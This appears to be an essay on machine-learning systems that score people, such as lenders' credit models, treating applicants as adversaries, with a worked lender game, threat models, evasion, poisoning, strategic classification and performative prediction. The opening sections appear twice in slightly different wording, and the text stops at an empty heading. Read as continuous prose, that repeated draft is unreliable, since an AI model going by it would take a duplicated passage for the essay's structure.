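# When the people scored by a machine-learning system are its adversaries

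## The scored person as attacker

Banks, governments and internet companies use machine-learning systems to make decisions about people, or to advise the officials who decide. Such a system fits a rule to past cases and applies it to new ones. A lender, for example, uses the records of earlier borrowers to fit a model that predicts whether a new applicant will repay, and accepts or refuses the applicant based on the prediction. Passport offices use similar systems to compare a photograph with a face, social networks use them to guess a user's age, and some states use them to sort through citizens' posts. The *decision subject* is the person the system decides about. The *operator* is the bank, state or company that runs the system and acts on its output. A *feature* is a measured input, such as income or the number of texts a person sends.

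People scored by a machine-learning system care about the result, and they can often change what the system sees. A loan applicant can leave a debt off a form, for example, and a citizen can delete a post. Computer security uses the word "attacker" for people who feed a system misleading inputs. But a lender's attackers, if that is the right name for them, are also the customers it has to score accurately. This affects how an operator should describe the threat and what data the system learns from.

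### Threat models, evasion and poisoning

A *threat model* states who may attack a system, what they want, what they know and what they can do. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) uses the customary headings of goals, knowledge and capabilities. The taxonomy of NIST (2025), the American standards institute, classifies attacks by goal, distinguishing those that make a system unusable, those that make it give the answer the attacker prefers, and those that steal private information. Knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker knows everything about the model, to "black-box", where the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Capabilities cover which data the attacker can alter and how often they can try.

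The results of security research mean little without a stated threat model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning in systems that act in the physical world, points out that an attack's success rate is meaningful only once someone has specified what the attacker could do and was trying to achieve, and that rates from different threat models are not comparable.

Two kinds of attack matter most here, and a spam filter illustrates both. *Evasion* means altering an input so that the model misjudges it, without changing the model itself. A spammer who knows that the filter reacts to certain words can misspell them so that the message gets through and readers still understand it. *Poisoning* means altering the data from which a model learns. NIST describes a 2008 attack in which researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from ordinary correspondence. A filter trained on those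 messages learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and began to reject legitimate mail that the attacker had never touched.

### The attacker that research assumed

Much of the research on evasion grew out of a discovery about images. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that they could take a picture that a neural network classified correctly, change its pixels so slightly that a person saw no difference, and make the network give another answer. A standard game followed. The attacker is an outsider who receives an example x, drawn at random, with the true label y. The attacker may add a change δ, up to a fixed size ε, and looks for the change that makes the model's error, or loss L, as large as possible:

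maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for the size of the change. In the early work, ε was so small that nobody would notice the change, but later papers often allowed visible ones. The defender has to publish a model first and then withstand every change the rule permits.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted well over fifty papers in which the attacker must, roughly, make changes that no human can detect. They argued that anyone who studies a set of permitted attacks in the name of security should offer at least one convincing real situation in which an attacker would face those limits. They found no compelling case for the limit to undetectable changes. A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but the viewers are on his side and will put up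 with heavy cropping. Spammers write their messages from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything up to its face lock. They also pointed out that a vandal could knock over a stop sign instead of adding subtle markings to make a self-driving car misread it, which was the literature's favourite example.

In a small experiment, Gilmer and colleagues also tested a defence for a model that reads handwritten digits. The defence had withstood every attack made under the standard rules. The researchers ignored the size limit and altered only the background of the images, leaving each digit perfectly legible, and the defence failed every time.

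Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, had helped to create the small-change game. In a lecture the same year, *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) called it a toy game with little bearing on practical security, but useful for basic research because it is clear and hard to win. That seems fair, and later evidence also suggests that the game describes real attackers poorly. NIST reports that researchers who examined real attempts to get past a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages found attackers cropping, masking and blurring images, with no sign of the mathematical optimisation on which the research literature had concentrated. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 industrial practitioners and found that all six of the most studied attacks applied to systems in use, but that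 researchers tended to assume that attackers have information they seldom have in practice.

Threat models have become more explicit since 2018. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a threat model as seven sets: the attacker's role, objectives, willingness to depart from the prescribed procedure, ability to adapt to the model's answers, number of queries, knowledge of the model and knowledge of the data. Its eight roles range from the data owner to the client who sends queries, but do not include the person being scored. The notation could represent that person as both data owner and client. The set that describes capability fits less well, because it records only whether the attacker follows the procedure, and a borrower who pays off a card to raise her score does follow it. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) comes closer to including the scored person. Its risk questionnaire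 covers one type of attacker at a time, and its examples include the customer, the employee and the external attacker.

### Six differences

A mail provider can block a spammer and lose nothing. Gilmer and colleagues note that a social network might ban someone at the first forbidden upload, which would make many attacks that need repeated attempts impractical. But a lender that turned away everyone with a motive to look creditworthy would have no borrowers, and a passport office exists to serve the same citizens who might deceive it. Such operators cannot exclude decision subjects as a class, so their defences have to work while they continue to serve them.

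Scored people also want different things from the attacker in the formula above, who gains from any error and gains more from larger ones. A loan applicant wants one particular decision about herself and doesn't benefit if the lender's whole model fails. Goodfellow makes this point formally, noting that an attacker's costs need not be the defender's costs with the sign reversed, as they are in the "minimax" games that people tend to imagine. The two sides' goals can even coincide. Suppose a model would wrongly refuse an applicant who would in fact repay. If she makes her record look better and gets the loan, she has misled the system into a correct decision, and the lender earns interest on the loan.

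The third difference is, I would argue, hidden in the formula's notation: the attacker moves x while the true label y stays put.

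## The scored person as attacker

Banks, governments and internet companies use machine-learning systems to make decisions about people, or to advise the officials who make them. These systems fit a rule to past cases and apply it to new ones. A lender, for example, fits a model to earlier borrowers' records to predict whether an applicant will repay, and uses the prediction to accept or refuse the applicant. Passport offices use similar systems to compare a photograph with a face, social networks use them to guess a user's age, and some governments use them to sort through what citizens post. The *decision subject* is the person the decision is about. The *operator* is the bank, government or company that runs the system and acts on its output. A *feature* is a measured input, such as income or the number of texts a person sends.

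The people being scored care about the outcome and can often change the system's inputs. An applicant can leave a debt off a form, for example, or a citizen can delete a post. In computer security, people who feed a system misleading inputs are called attackers. A lender's attackers, if that is the right name for them, are also its customers, so the lender has to accurately score people who have a reason to mislead it. This affects both how an operator should describe the threat and the data the system is trained on.

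### Threat models, evasion and poisoning

A *threat model* describes who may attack a system, what they want, what they know and what they can do. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) uses the customary headings of goals, knowledge and capabilities. For goals, the taxonomy from NIST (2025), the American standards institute, distinguishes attacks that make a system unusable, attacks that make it give the answer the attacker prefers, and attacks that steal private information. Knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker knows everything about the model, to "black-box", where the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Capabilities cover which data the attacker can alter and how often they can try.

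The results of security research mean little without a threat model, which states what the attacker could do and was trying to achieve. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning in systems that act in the physical world, makes the point that an attack's success rate is meaningful only if the threat model is specified, and that rates from different threat models are not comparable.

Two kinds of attack matter most here, and a spam filter illustrates both. *Evasion* means altering an input at decision time so that the model misjudges it, without changing the model itself. For example, a spammer who knows that the filter reacts to certain words can misspell them so that the message gets through and people can still read it. *Poisoning* means altering the data from which a model learns. NIST describes a 2008 attack in which researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from ordinary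 correspondence. A filter trained on those messages learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and rejected legitimate mail that the attacker had never touched.

### The attacker that research assumed

Much of the research on evasion grew out of a discovery about images. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that they could take a picture that a neural network classified correctly, change its pixels so slightly that a person saw no difference, and make the network give another answer. A standard game followed. The attacker is an outsider who receives a random example x with the true label y. The attacker may add a change δ, up to a fixed size ε, and looks for the change that makes the model's error, or loss L, as large as possible:

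maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for the size of the change. In early work, ε was so small that nobody would notice the change, but later papers often allowed visible changes. The defender has to commit to a model first and then withstand every change the rule permits.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted well over fifty papers that roughly limit the attacker to small changes to an existing input. They argued that anyone who studies a set of permitted attacks in the name of security should offer at least one convincing real situation in which an attacker would face those limits. They looked for such situations and found no compelling case of an attacker who must make changes that no human can detect. The literature's favourite example was a stop sign altered slightly so that a self-driving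 car misreads it, but they pointed out that a vandal could knock the sign over instead. The other attackers they considered had more freedom. A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but his viewers want the stream to work and will tolerate heavy cropping. Spammers write their messages from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything up to its face lock.

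In a small experiment, Gilmer and colleagues also tested a defence for a model that reads handwritten digits. No attempt to break it under the standard rules had succeeded. They ignored the limit on the size of changes and altered only the background of the images, leaving each digit legible. The defence's measured robustness was 0%.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author who had helped create the small-change game, still saw a use for it. In his lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), he called it a toy game with little bearing on practical security, but useful for basic research because it is clear and hard to win. That seems fair, and later evidence also suggests that the game describes real attackers poorly. NIST reports that researchers who examined real attempts to evade a commercial phishing-page detector found attackers cropping, masking and blurring images, but none of the mathematical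 optimisation on which the literature had concentrated. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 industrial practitioners and found that the threat models behind the six most studied attacks all applied in practice, but that researchers tended to assume attackers had information that real ones seldom have.

Threat models have become more explicit since 2018. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a threat model as seven sets: the attacker's role, objectives, willingness to depart from the prescribed procedure, ability to adapt to the model's answers, number of queries, knowledge of the model and knowledge of the data. Its eight roles range from the owner of the data to the client who sends queries, with no separate role for the person the model scores. That person could be described as both data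 owner and client. The capability set fits less well because it records only whether the attacker follows the procedure, and a borrower who pays off a card to raise her score does follow it. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) comes closer to covering the scored person. An operator fills in its risk questionnaire for one type of attacker at a time, and the examples include a customer, an employee and an external attacker.

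### How a decision subject differs

A mail provider can block a spammer and lose nothing. As Gilmer and colleagues note, a social network might ban someone at the first forbidden upload, which rules out attacks that need many attempts. But a lender that turned away everyone with a motive to look creditworthy would have no borrowers, and a passport office has to serve the same citizens who might deceive it. Operators cannot exclude decision subjects as a class, so their defences have to work while attackers still have access to the system.

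The attacker in the formula gains from any error, and gains more from larger ones. A loan applicant gains from one particular decision about herself, and it doesn't help her if the lender's model fails altogether. Goodfellow states this point formally, noting that an attacker's loss need not be the defender's loss with the sign reversed, although people tend to imagine security games that way. The two sides can even benefit from the same outcome. Suppose a model would wrongly refuse an applicant who would repay. If she embellishes her record and gets the loan, she has misled the system into a correct decision, and the lender earns the interest.

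The formula also implicitly assumes that the attacker changes the input x but not the true label y. This holds for images, since a doctored picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. Decision subjects, however, can change y as well. An applicant can falsify the record of her income, or she can take a second job, which raises her actual income. A limit on the size of the change can't distinguish these cases, because a large change may be honest.

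Decision subjects are also numerous, and they can use what one of them discovers. Most machine learning relies on the assumption that cases arrive independently. Goodfellow observes that an attacker can break this assumption by finding a single mistake and submitting it over and over. Applicants can produce the same repetition without a single attacker if a tip spreads among them. But not everyone can act on the tip, because the *manipulation cost*, the money, effort, risk or inconvenience it takes to change a feature, varies from person to person. Someone with rich relatives can keep a large sum in her account for the month before she applies, which someone without them cannot do, so a lender that rewards a high balance is partly rewarding applicants for having rich relatives.

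These differences in cost are hard to observe from outside. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024), which uses health-insurance fraud as its model case, assigns each agent a number for how strongly it is deterred from gaming. The paper proves that the data can be used to rank the agents but give only a lower bound on each agent's number. An auditor could therefore know whom to look at first without knowing how much anyone had been deterred.

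Some people who attack a system that scores them have a legitimate grievance, and an operator that counts every successful attack as a loss will count theirs too. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) notes that a face-recognition system cannot tell a protester's mask from a bank robber's, and that attacking a closed credit model may be one of the few ways to find out whether it uses race or gender.

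Finally, subjects' behaviour becomes training data when operators periodically *retrain* a model, that is, fit it again on data gathered while an earlier version was in use. NIST describes the danger in industrial plants, where engineers retrain attack detectors on operating data because the normal signals drift. An intruder can feed in false sensor readings during retraining and so cause the retrained detector to miss a later attack. Loan applicants can affect a model in a similar way without intending to. If a lender rewards frequent texting and thousands of people start to text more, the next model is trained on a population in which texting predicts repayment less well than it used to. Each applicant practised evasion at most, but their combined effect is much like that of poisoning.

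### Manipulation and improvement

The legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) identify three kinds of moves that people make against algorithms that score them: avoidance, alteration and obfuscation. Alteration covers acts that an operator ought to treat very differently from one another, so it helps to divide it further.

Suppose a lender scores applicants for small loans on their phone use and existing debts. An applicant can lie by doctoring her phone log or leaving a debt off the form. She can send needless texts to raise her score, in which case the log is accurate but she is no more likely to repay. She can pay off a debt. She can also avoid the lender by borrowing from a cousin, or hide part of her life from it by using a second phone.

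The lie and the pointless texts are both *manipulation*, because the applicant changes a feature to get a better decision without changing the quality the lender wants to measure. Paying off the debt is *improvement*, because the feature changes only because that quality has changed. Checking documents will catch the lie but won't help with the texts, since the record of them is true and sending them is usually legal. A lender that made improvement harder would be working against its own interests.

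The line between gaming a score and improving is not always clear. A borrower might pay off her credit card a week before applying for a loan and run the balance up again a week afterwards. Her debt really was lower for a short time, but whether she improved depends on what the lender wanted to measure. A lender interested in her habits over the next two years learns little from that brief drop.

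This distinction matters for the argument that operators must keep their scoring rules secret. Sax and Wang (2025) note in *From threat to opportunity* that gaming the system (strategic attempts to get a better outcome than the design intended) is usually seen as a threat to online services. Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that people can game a decision rule in only a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. Much depends on how closely a feature tracks the quality of interest and how easily the subject can alter it. Changing a feature that tracks the quality closely mostly means improving, and publishing the rule doesn't help people game a feature they cannot alter. The argument is persuasive, but the range will differ between a phone log and a tax return, and only evidence from actual systems can show how narrow it is.

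### Attacker, rational agent, holder of rights

Security researchers see the scored person as an attacker and ask how to make the attack fail. Sometimes that is plainly the right approach. NIST reports that in the second half of 2020 the American identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks by people using masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently.

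Economists assume a rational agent who weighs the benefit of a better decision against what it takes to obtain one. On this view, the extra texts are a predictable response to a badly chosen reward, and a sensible operator anticipates that response when choosing its rule. The study of classifiers under this assumption is called *strategic classification*. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute makes a related point in its discussion of Ziewitz's sociological research on gaming. It stresses that systems elicit some kinds of behaviour as well as measuring it, which makes it hard to divide users simply into honest people and cheats.

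Lawyers and human-rights scholars begin with what the operator owes the person being scored: fair treatment, a reason for the decision, and perhaps some part of life that nobody scores. Bambauer and Zarsky therefore weigh autonomy and the fair distribution of outcomes alongside accuracy and efficiency. On this approach, it is easier than on the other two to argue that an operator may have no right to the accurate answer it is trying to get.

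A security taxonomy would class all three people in the table below as evaders. The penalties are typical but vary by country. They are part of the manipulation cost, and they do not match the harm done. The dissident, for example, may risk the heaviest penalty without taking anyone's money.

| Decision subject | Goal | Means | Penalty if caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applicant | A loan, or a cheaper one | False income, omitted debts, behaviour staged for the score | Refusal; possible prosecution for fraud if the applicant lied |
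| Passport applicant | A passport in a false identity, or one that another person can use | An altered photograph, false supporting documents | Refusal or cancellation; possible prosecution |
| Dissident | To speak or protest without the state identifying them | Masks, disguised wording, silence | From a deleted post to prison, depending on the state |

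## A worked game between a lender and its applicants

Of these three people, the loan applicant is the easiest to model formally, because money can measure both what she wants and what she would pay to get it. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, built the model that most later work on such contests starts from. In their opening example, a school's admissions office might want to count the books in applicants' homes, because children whose parents own many books tend to do well. But books are cheap, and parents who learn about this can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

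### The rules of the game

The lender moves first and publishes a rule f, which gives 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. An applicant with features x sees the rule and decides whether to change them. Moving to other features x′ costs her c(x, x′), which is the manipulation cost as a fraction of what the loan is worth to her. She chooses the x′ that leaves her best off:

maximise f(x′) − c(x, x′)

This choice is her *best response*. The lender knows the costs and can work out everyone's best response in advance, so it looks for the rule that will classify the most applicants correctly after they have responded. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy before the other responds.

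The model judges the lender's decisions against the applicants' original features, so every change is manipulation by assumption and nobody can improve.

Imagine 200 applicants, one at each whole-number score from 500 to 699. Those at 600 or above repay, and the rest default. A loan is worth 100 to every applicant, and each extra point costs 2 to fake. An applicant who would exactly break even goes ahead and fakes. (Hardt and colleagues have her stay put, which would change some of the counts below slightly.)

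If nobody could fake anything, a cutoff of 600 would sort these people perfectly. Once the lender publishes that cutoff, applicants will buy up to 50 points to get a loan worth 100, so everyone from 550 to 599 moves up to 600. They go no higher because further points cost money and gain nothing. The lender now has 51 people at a score where it used to have one, and 50 of them default. Economists call such a pile on the favourable side of a threshold *bunching*, and real scores on Colombia's poverty index showed it.

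After the faking, the share of people at 600 who repay has fallen from all of them to 1 in 51, so the relation between the feature and the outcome has changed. A change only in the mix of applicants would be a milder problem. If an advertising campaign had brought in fifty more people who really scored 600, the lender would have different customers, but people at 600 would still repay and the old rule would still work. A common repair for a changed mix is to give old cases new weights until they resemble the current applicants. That repair fails here because the old records contain no defaults at 600, so reweighting them cannot reproduce the current default rate at that score.

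The damage can also be large with more realistic data. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reports a test on spam data in which a model that did not account for gaming was 81% accurate on unaltered cases. When the researchers let the simulated subjects respond, accuracy fell to about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What the lender can work out in advance

The lender can solve its problem by moving the cutoff to 650. An applicant at 600 pays exactly 100 to raise her score to 650. An applicant at 599 would have to pay 102, so she stays where she is. All 100 good borrowers get loans, and nobody else does.

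Hardt and colleagues proved that something similar works whenever the cost of a move has a form they call *separable*:

c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}

Here c₂ is the cost assigned to the applicant's new features, and c₁ is the credit subtracted for the features they started with. In the example, both equal twice the score divided by 100. An applicant who has to move will choose the accepted features with the lowest c₂, so that lowest value alone determines who gets in. The lender therefore has only one number to find, even with dozens of features. The algorithm takes a sample of people with known outcomes, tries each candidate cutoff, counts the mistakes that would remain after everyone had responded, and keeps the cutoff with the fewest. With enough data, it comes as close as the lender likes to the best achievable accuracy. This holds even when the true pattern of who repays is too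 intricate for any efficient algorithm to learn, because no rule can use the pattern's fine detail once applicants move.

Costs don't have to take this form. Applicants may have several routes to a better score, each with its own separable cost. The algorithm can handle a few such routes, but its computing time grows exponentially with their number. For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. This holds even if the lender already knows who will repay. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore turns to rules that are only locally best, which no small change would improve.

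A more practical worry is that the lender has to know what manipulation costs its applicants. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using a cost function they had deliberately made somewhat inaccurate, and it still beat a standard classifier when people gamed the system even a little. But with the linear costs they used, a subject can lower any feature for free, and *Strategic Classification Made Practical* points out that some moves therefore cost nothing. Few researchers have measured what manipulation costs real people, though an experiment with phone data in Kenya did.

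### Who pays for the higher cutoff

At a cutoff of 650, the lender is better off but many creditworthy applicants are worse off. The fifty people with scores from 600 to 649 would have repaid anyway, and they now pay between 2 and 100 each, 51 on average, to reach the cutoff. Milli and her co-authors note that creditworthy Americans do something similar when they open credit lines only to raise their scores.

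Total spending on fakery doesn't fall, either. At a cutoff of 600, fifty bad borrowers spend 2,550 between them. Raising the cutoff to 650 lets the lender avoid fifty bad loans, but fifty good borrowers who had no need to fake before now spend the same 2,550.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, gave this bill a name and a definition. The *social burden* of a rule is the average, over everyone who deserves a loan, of the least that each would have to pay to get one:

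social burden = average of [smallest c(x, x′) with f(x′) = 1], over people with y = 1

The burden is an average over all good borrowers, including those who pay nothing and those who give up because the price is too high. In the example, the borrowers who move at 650 pay 51 on average, but the burden over all 100 good borrowers is half that, 25.5.

| Cutoff | Loans made | Bad loans | Good borrowers refused | Social burden |
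|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 150 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 625 | 125 | 25 | 0 | 6.5 |
| 650 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 25.5 |
| 660 | 90 | 0 | 10 | 36.6 |

Milli and colleagues proved that this trade-off holds whenever an applicant's costs rise as they try to look more creditworthy. Any cutoff that makes the lender more accurate than the one that ignores gaming (600 in the example) also increases the social burden. The reasonable choices lie between 600 and 650, the cutoff that maximises accuracy after gaming. Going above 650 benefits nobody, because the lender loses good customers and the remaining ones bear a heavier burden.

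Earlier research had mostly considered the two ends of this range, but Milli and colleagues argue for a point between them. The table gives some support for this. Raising the cutoff from 600 to 625 removes half of the bad loans and adds 6.5 to the burden, while removing the other half adds another 19. How to weigh the burden against the defaults is a question of values, and a lender under competitive pressure has little reason to give the burden any weight.

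### When faking costs some people more

So far a point has cost everyone the same. Suppose it costs some people 4. A loan justifies buying at most 25 points for them, so those who start between 600 and 624 won't try to reach the cutoff of 650, although all of them would repay. The lender's previously perfect rule now excludes these good borrowers because points cost them more.

Lowering the cutoff brings back the other error, lending to people who will default. Suppose there are two applicants at each score, one who pays 2 a point and one who pays 4. At 650 the lender wrongly refuses 25 people, all of whom pay 4. At 625 it refuses no good borrowers but lends to 25 people who will default, all of whom pay 2. Anywhere in between, it makes some of each mistake, for a total of 25, and no single cutoff gives a lower total.

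Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, proved that this pattern holds generally in their model. If one group always faces higher costs and the lender has to use the same rule for both, the lender's best rule wrongly admits some members of the lower-cost group and wrongly excludes some members of the higher-cost group. Their running example is the SAT, the American college admissions test, for which richer families can buy coaching and repeat attempts.

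Hu and colleagues found cases in which the obvious remedy, subsidising the people with higher costs, benefits only the lender. The example can reproduce one. Suppose the lender minds losing a good borrower slightly more than making a bad loan, so it starts with a cutoff of 625. It then pays half the cost for everyone who pays 4 a point. Both groups now pay 2 a point, and the lender can raise the cutoff to 650 and sort everyone correctly. But a good borrower from the subsidised group who started at 610 used to pay 60 to reach 625, and now pays 80 to reach 650. Someone at 630 used to pay nothing and now pays 40. The other group has to climb further without any subsidy. No applicant is better off, and most of those affected are worse off. The subsidy costs the lender 2,550 and prevents 25 bad loans, so the lender gains if a bad loan costs it more than 102.

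Fairness rules that compare acceptance rates may not help much. Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, showed that a lender can accept the same share of two groups and still leave one of them with higher manipulation costs. An acceptance rate counts an applicant one point below the cutoff the same as one eighty points below it, although the first needs only a small change to qualify. They propose limiting the difference in manipulation costs in addition to the usual constraint on acceptance rates, and in their tests on two financial data sets this lowered costs for the minority group.

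### Retraining on applicants who have already moved

Few lenders solve the game before they publish a rule, because it is easier to publish one, see who defaults and retrain. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied the effects of repeated retraining in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the thing it predicts. This can happen without any gaming. If a bank charges an applicant more interest because it thinks she is risky, the extra interest makes her more likely to default.

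Write θ for a rule and D(θ) for the people and outcomes that appear when the lender uses it. Retraining then means:

next θ = the rule with the smallest loss on data from D(current θ)

The lender starts with a cutoff of 600. Each round brings a new batch of 200 applicants, and each point again costs every applicant 2. The lender sees a pile at 600, where 50 of 51 people default, and reliable borrowers from 601 up. The best cutoff on these data is 601, which excludes the whole pile and loses one good borrower. The lender publishes 601, and the next batch forms a new pile there, with 49 defaults. The cutoff keeps rising one point at a time. At 624, 26 of the 51 people in the pile still default, so the lender raises the cutoff again. At 625, refusing the pile would lose 26 good borrowers to avoid 25 bad ones, so the lender keeps that cutoff and makes 25 bad loans in every batch from then on.

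Perdomo and colleagues call such a rule *performatively stable*. It is the best rule for the data it brings about, so retraining returns the same rule. The *performatively optimal* rule has the smallest loss when each rule is judged on the data it brings about. In the example, that rule is a cutoff of 650. A lender using a cutoff of 625 cannot find it from its records. In those records, a cutoff of 650 would refuse 50 good borrowers, because nobody has yet had a reason to move up to 650.

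A cutoff of 650 would also be stable, but a lender that started there might not keep it. Complete records from that cutoff would show defaulters below 600, nobody from 600 to 649, and good borrowers from 650 up. Any cutoff from 600 to 650 would separate the two groups perfectly, so a manager could reasonably conclude that 650 is needlessly strict. If she lowered it to 600, the lender would make fifty bad loans in the next batch.

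Perdomo and colleagues found conditions under which retraining works well. The loss must be smooth and strongly convex, which roughly means shaped like a bowl with one clear lowest point, and a small change in the rule must cause only a small change in the population. Retraining then quickly approaches a stable rule that is close to the optimal one. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. A loss that counts mistakes on either side of a cutoff is neither smooth nor strongly convex, since one extra point turns 51 acceptances into refusals.

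The stable forecast and the optimal one can differ even when the conditions hold. In the paper's simplest example, a forecaster predicts a biased coin, and the forecast itself affects the bias. Let μ be the strength of the coin's own bias and ε the influence of the forecast. Retraining settles at μ/(1 − ε), but the best forecast is μ/(1 − 2ε). When μ and ε are both 0.2, these are 0.25 and about 0.33. The best forecast overstates the coin's bias because overstating it makes the coin more predictable.

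Recent theory has relaxed the conditions for stability. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that an operator using a "no-regret" method reaches a stable result, however the population responds, if it picks at random among the rules it has used. The average loss of a no-regret method approaches that of the best fixed rule in hindsight. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that this approach requires the operator to deploy a great many models, and sets out to reduce the number. The number matters to a lender because each deployment is a round of real loans. A stable rule can still be a poor one, as it is for the lender stuck at 625.

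### The loans that nobody made

The example also makes the lender's task easier by assuming that it learns whether every applicant would have repaid. A real lender learns this only about people who receive a loan. It would make 90 loans with a cutoff of 660 and 100 with a cutoff of 650, and would see no defaults in either case. If it used 660, its repayment records would not show that it had turned away ten good borrowers.

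A lender can see which of its loans went bad, but not which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. So a lender that retrains only on its own loans can discover that its cutoff is too low, but it gets no comparable evidence that its cutoff is too high.

Much of the theory assumes that the problem does not arise. The algorithm in Hardt and colleagues' paper learns from a sample of the whole population, with each person's original features and true outcome. Such data are hard to obtain once a published rule has been in use for a while. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) assume in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* that the lender sees each applicant's true label after the decision, whether or not it made the loan.

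A lender could get such labels by granting a random few of the applications it would normally refuse and accepting the resulting defaults. If applicants knew about this, they would also have slightly less reason to fake. If those below the cutoff had a one-in-ten chance of a loan, crossing it would be worth 90 instead of 100, and applicants would buy at most 45 points.

### When a rule makes people better borrowers

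Suppose applicants can also raise their scores honestly, at a cost of 3 a point, by paying off debts and building up savings, which makes them able to repay. Nobody does this while faking costs 2 a point. If the lender starts checking documents and this raises the cost of faking to 4, then at a cutoff of 600, everyone from 567 to 599 improves honestly, because that is now the cheapest way to get a loan. The lender makes 133 loans, all of them good. The same cutoff led to fifty bad loans when faking was cheaper than improving.

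Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan generalized this idea in 2018. In their model, a person divides her effort among several activities, some useful and some not, and each activity raises the visible features at its own rate. A rule can induce a useful activity only if no other combination of activities would produce equally good features for less effort. They also proved that if any rule that rewards higher feature values can induce the activity, a simple weighted sum of the features can too. A lender that wants applicants to improve can therefore use a simple formula, but it must put the weight on features that are easier to earn than to fake.

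The lender also has to know what causes repayment. John Miller and co-authors argued in 2020 that a lender cannot design a rule to encourage improvement without solving a problem of causal inference, which means finding out which features would change the outcome if someone changed them. The school that counted books had a good predictor, but giving a family more books may do nothing for the child. Even when an applicant pays off debt, the obvious case of improvement, some of the gain in score may not reflect a better chance of repaying a loan. Keswani and Celis describe two people with the same income, card debt and credit limit who each receive a $1,200 government cheque. One puts all of it towards the card, and the other splits it equally between the card and savings. The first ends up with the higher credit score, although they are arguably just as likely to repay a loan.

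### Applicants who misjudge, and rules they cannot see

The applicants in the example know the rule and calculate perfectly. Milli and colleagues think people are unlikely to respond so exactly. It matters which way people depart from the calculation, because a lender that has raised its cutoff in anticipation is relying on applicants to raise their scores.

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) applies three findings from the psychology of choice. People feel losses more strongly than gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point, and misjudge probabilities, often by giving too much weight to small ones. Suppose applicants feel the cost of faking twice as strongly as they should. They then behave as if a point cost 4, and at a cutoff of 650 the good borrowers with scores from 600 to 624 give up. The lender has set its cutoff to counter manipulation that never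 happened, an error Lv and colleagues call over-defence. Applicants may also try harder than a rational person would, which leads to under-defence. If they acted as though the loan were worth 120, ten defaulters would get past the same cutoff.

The lender can't correct for this without knowing which bias dominates among its own applicants. Lv and colleagues take the biases from general psychology and test their method on synthetic and existing data sets, so they make a good case that the error could matter but don't establish how large it is in lending.

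Applicants may also not respond exactly because the lender hides the rule. If nobody could find out that the cutoff was 600, nobody would fake, the lender would make no mistakes and no good borrower would pay anything, which is why operators like secrecy. Hardt and colleagues object that rules leak and that outsiders can often infer them from decisions. Shao and colleagues ask what happens when applicants can't see the current rule but remember the old ones.

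Suppose the lender has used 600 for years and secretly changes to 650. The good borrowers from 600 to 649 believe they already qualify, so they do nothing, and the lender refuses all fifty of them. If it had announced the change, they would have raised their scores to 650 and it would have made no mistakes. Shao and colleagues prove that this kind of harm can be severe in a model where applicants respond to a weighted average of past rules. In the worst case, the lender's mistakes multiply by a factor that grows with the length of the applicants' memory or with the number of different starting points that can lead to the same features. These worst cases apply to a lender still searching for the right rule. In their model, a lender that had found the right rule and never changed it would make no mistakes, whether or not it published the rule. The result therefore counts against combining secrecy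 with frequent retraining, as many operators would probably want to do.

Applicants who can't see the rule may still know someone who got a loan. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) models people who copy accepted applicants similar to themselves because they expect the lender to treat similar people alike. In the example, someone at 580 whose friend got a loan with 620 might pay 80 to match the friend's score, when 40 would have been enough to reach the cutoff. Such copying would spread the fakers over a range of scores instead of clustering them at 600, making them harder to spot.

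### When a good cover letter became cheap

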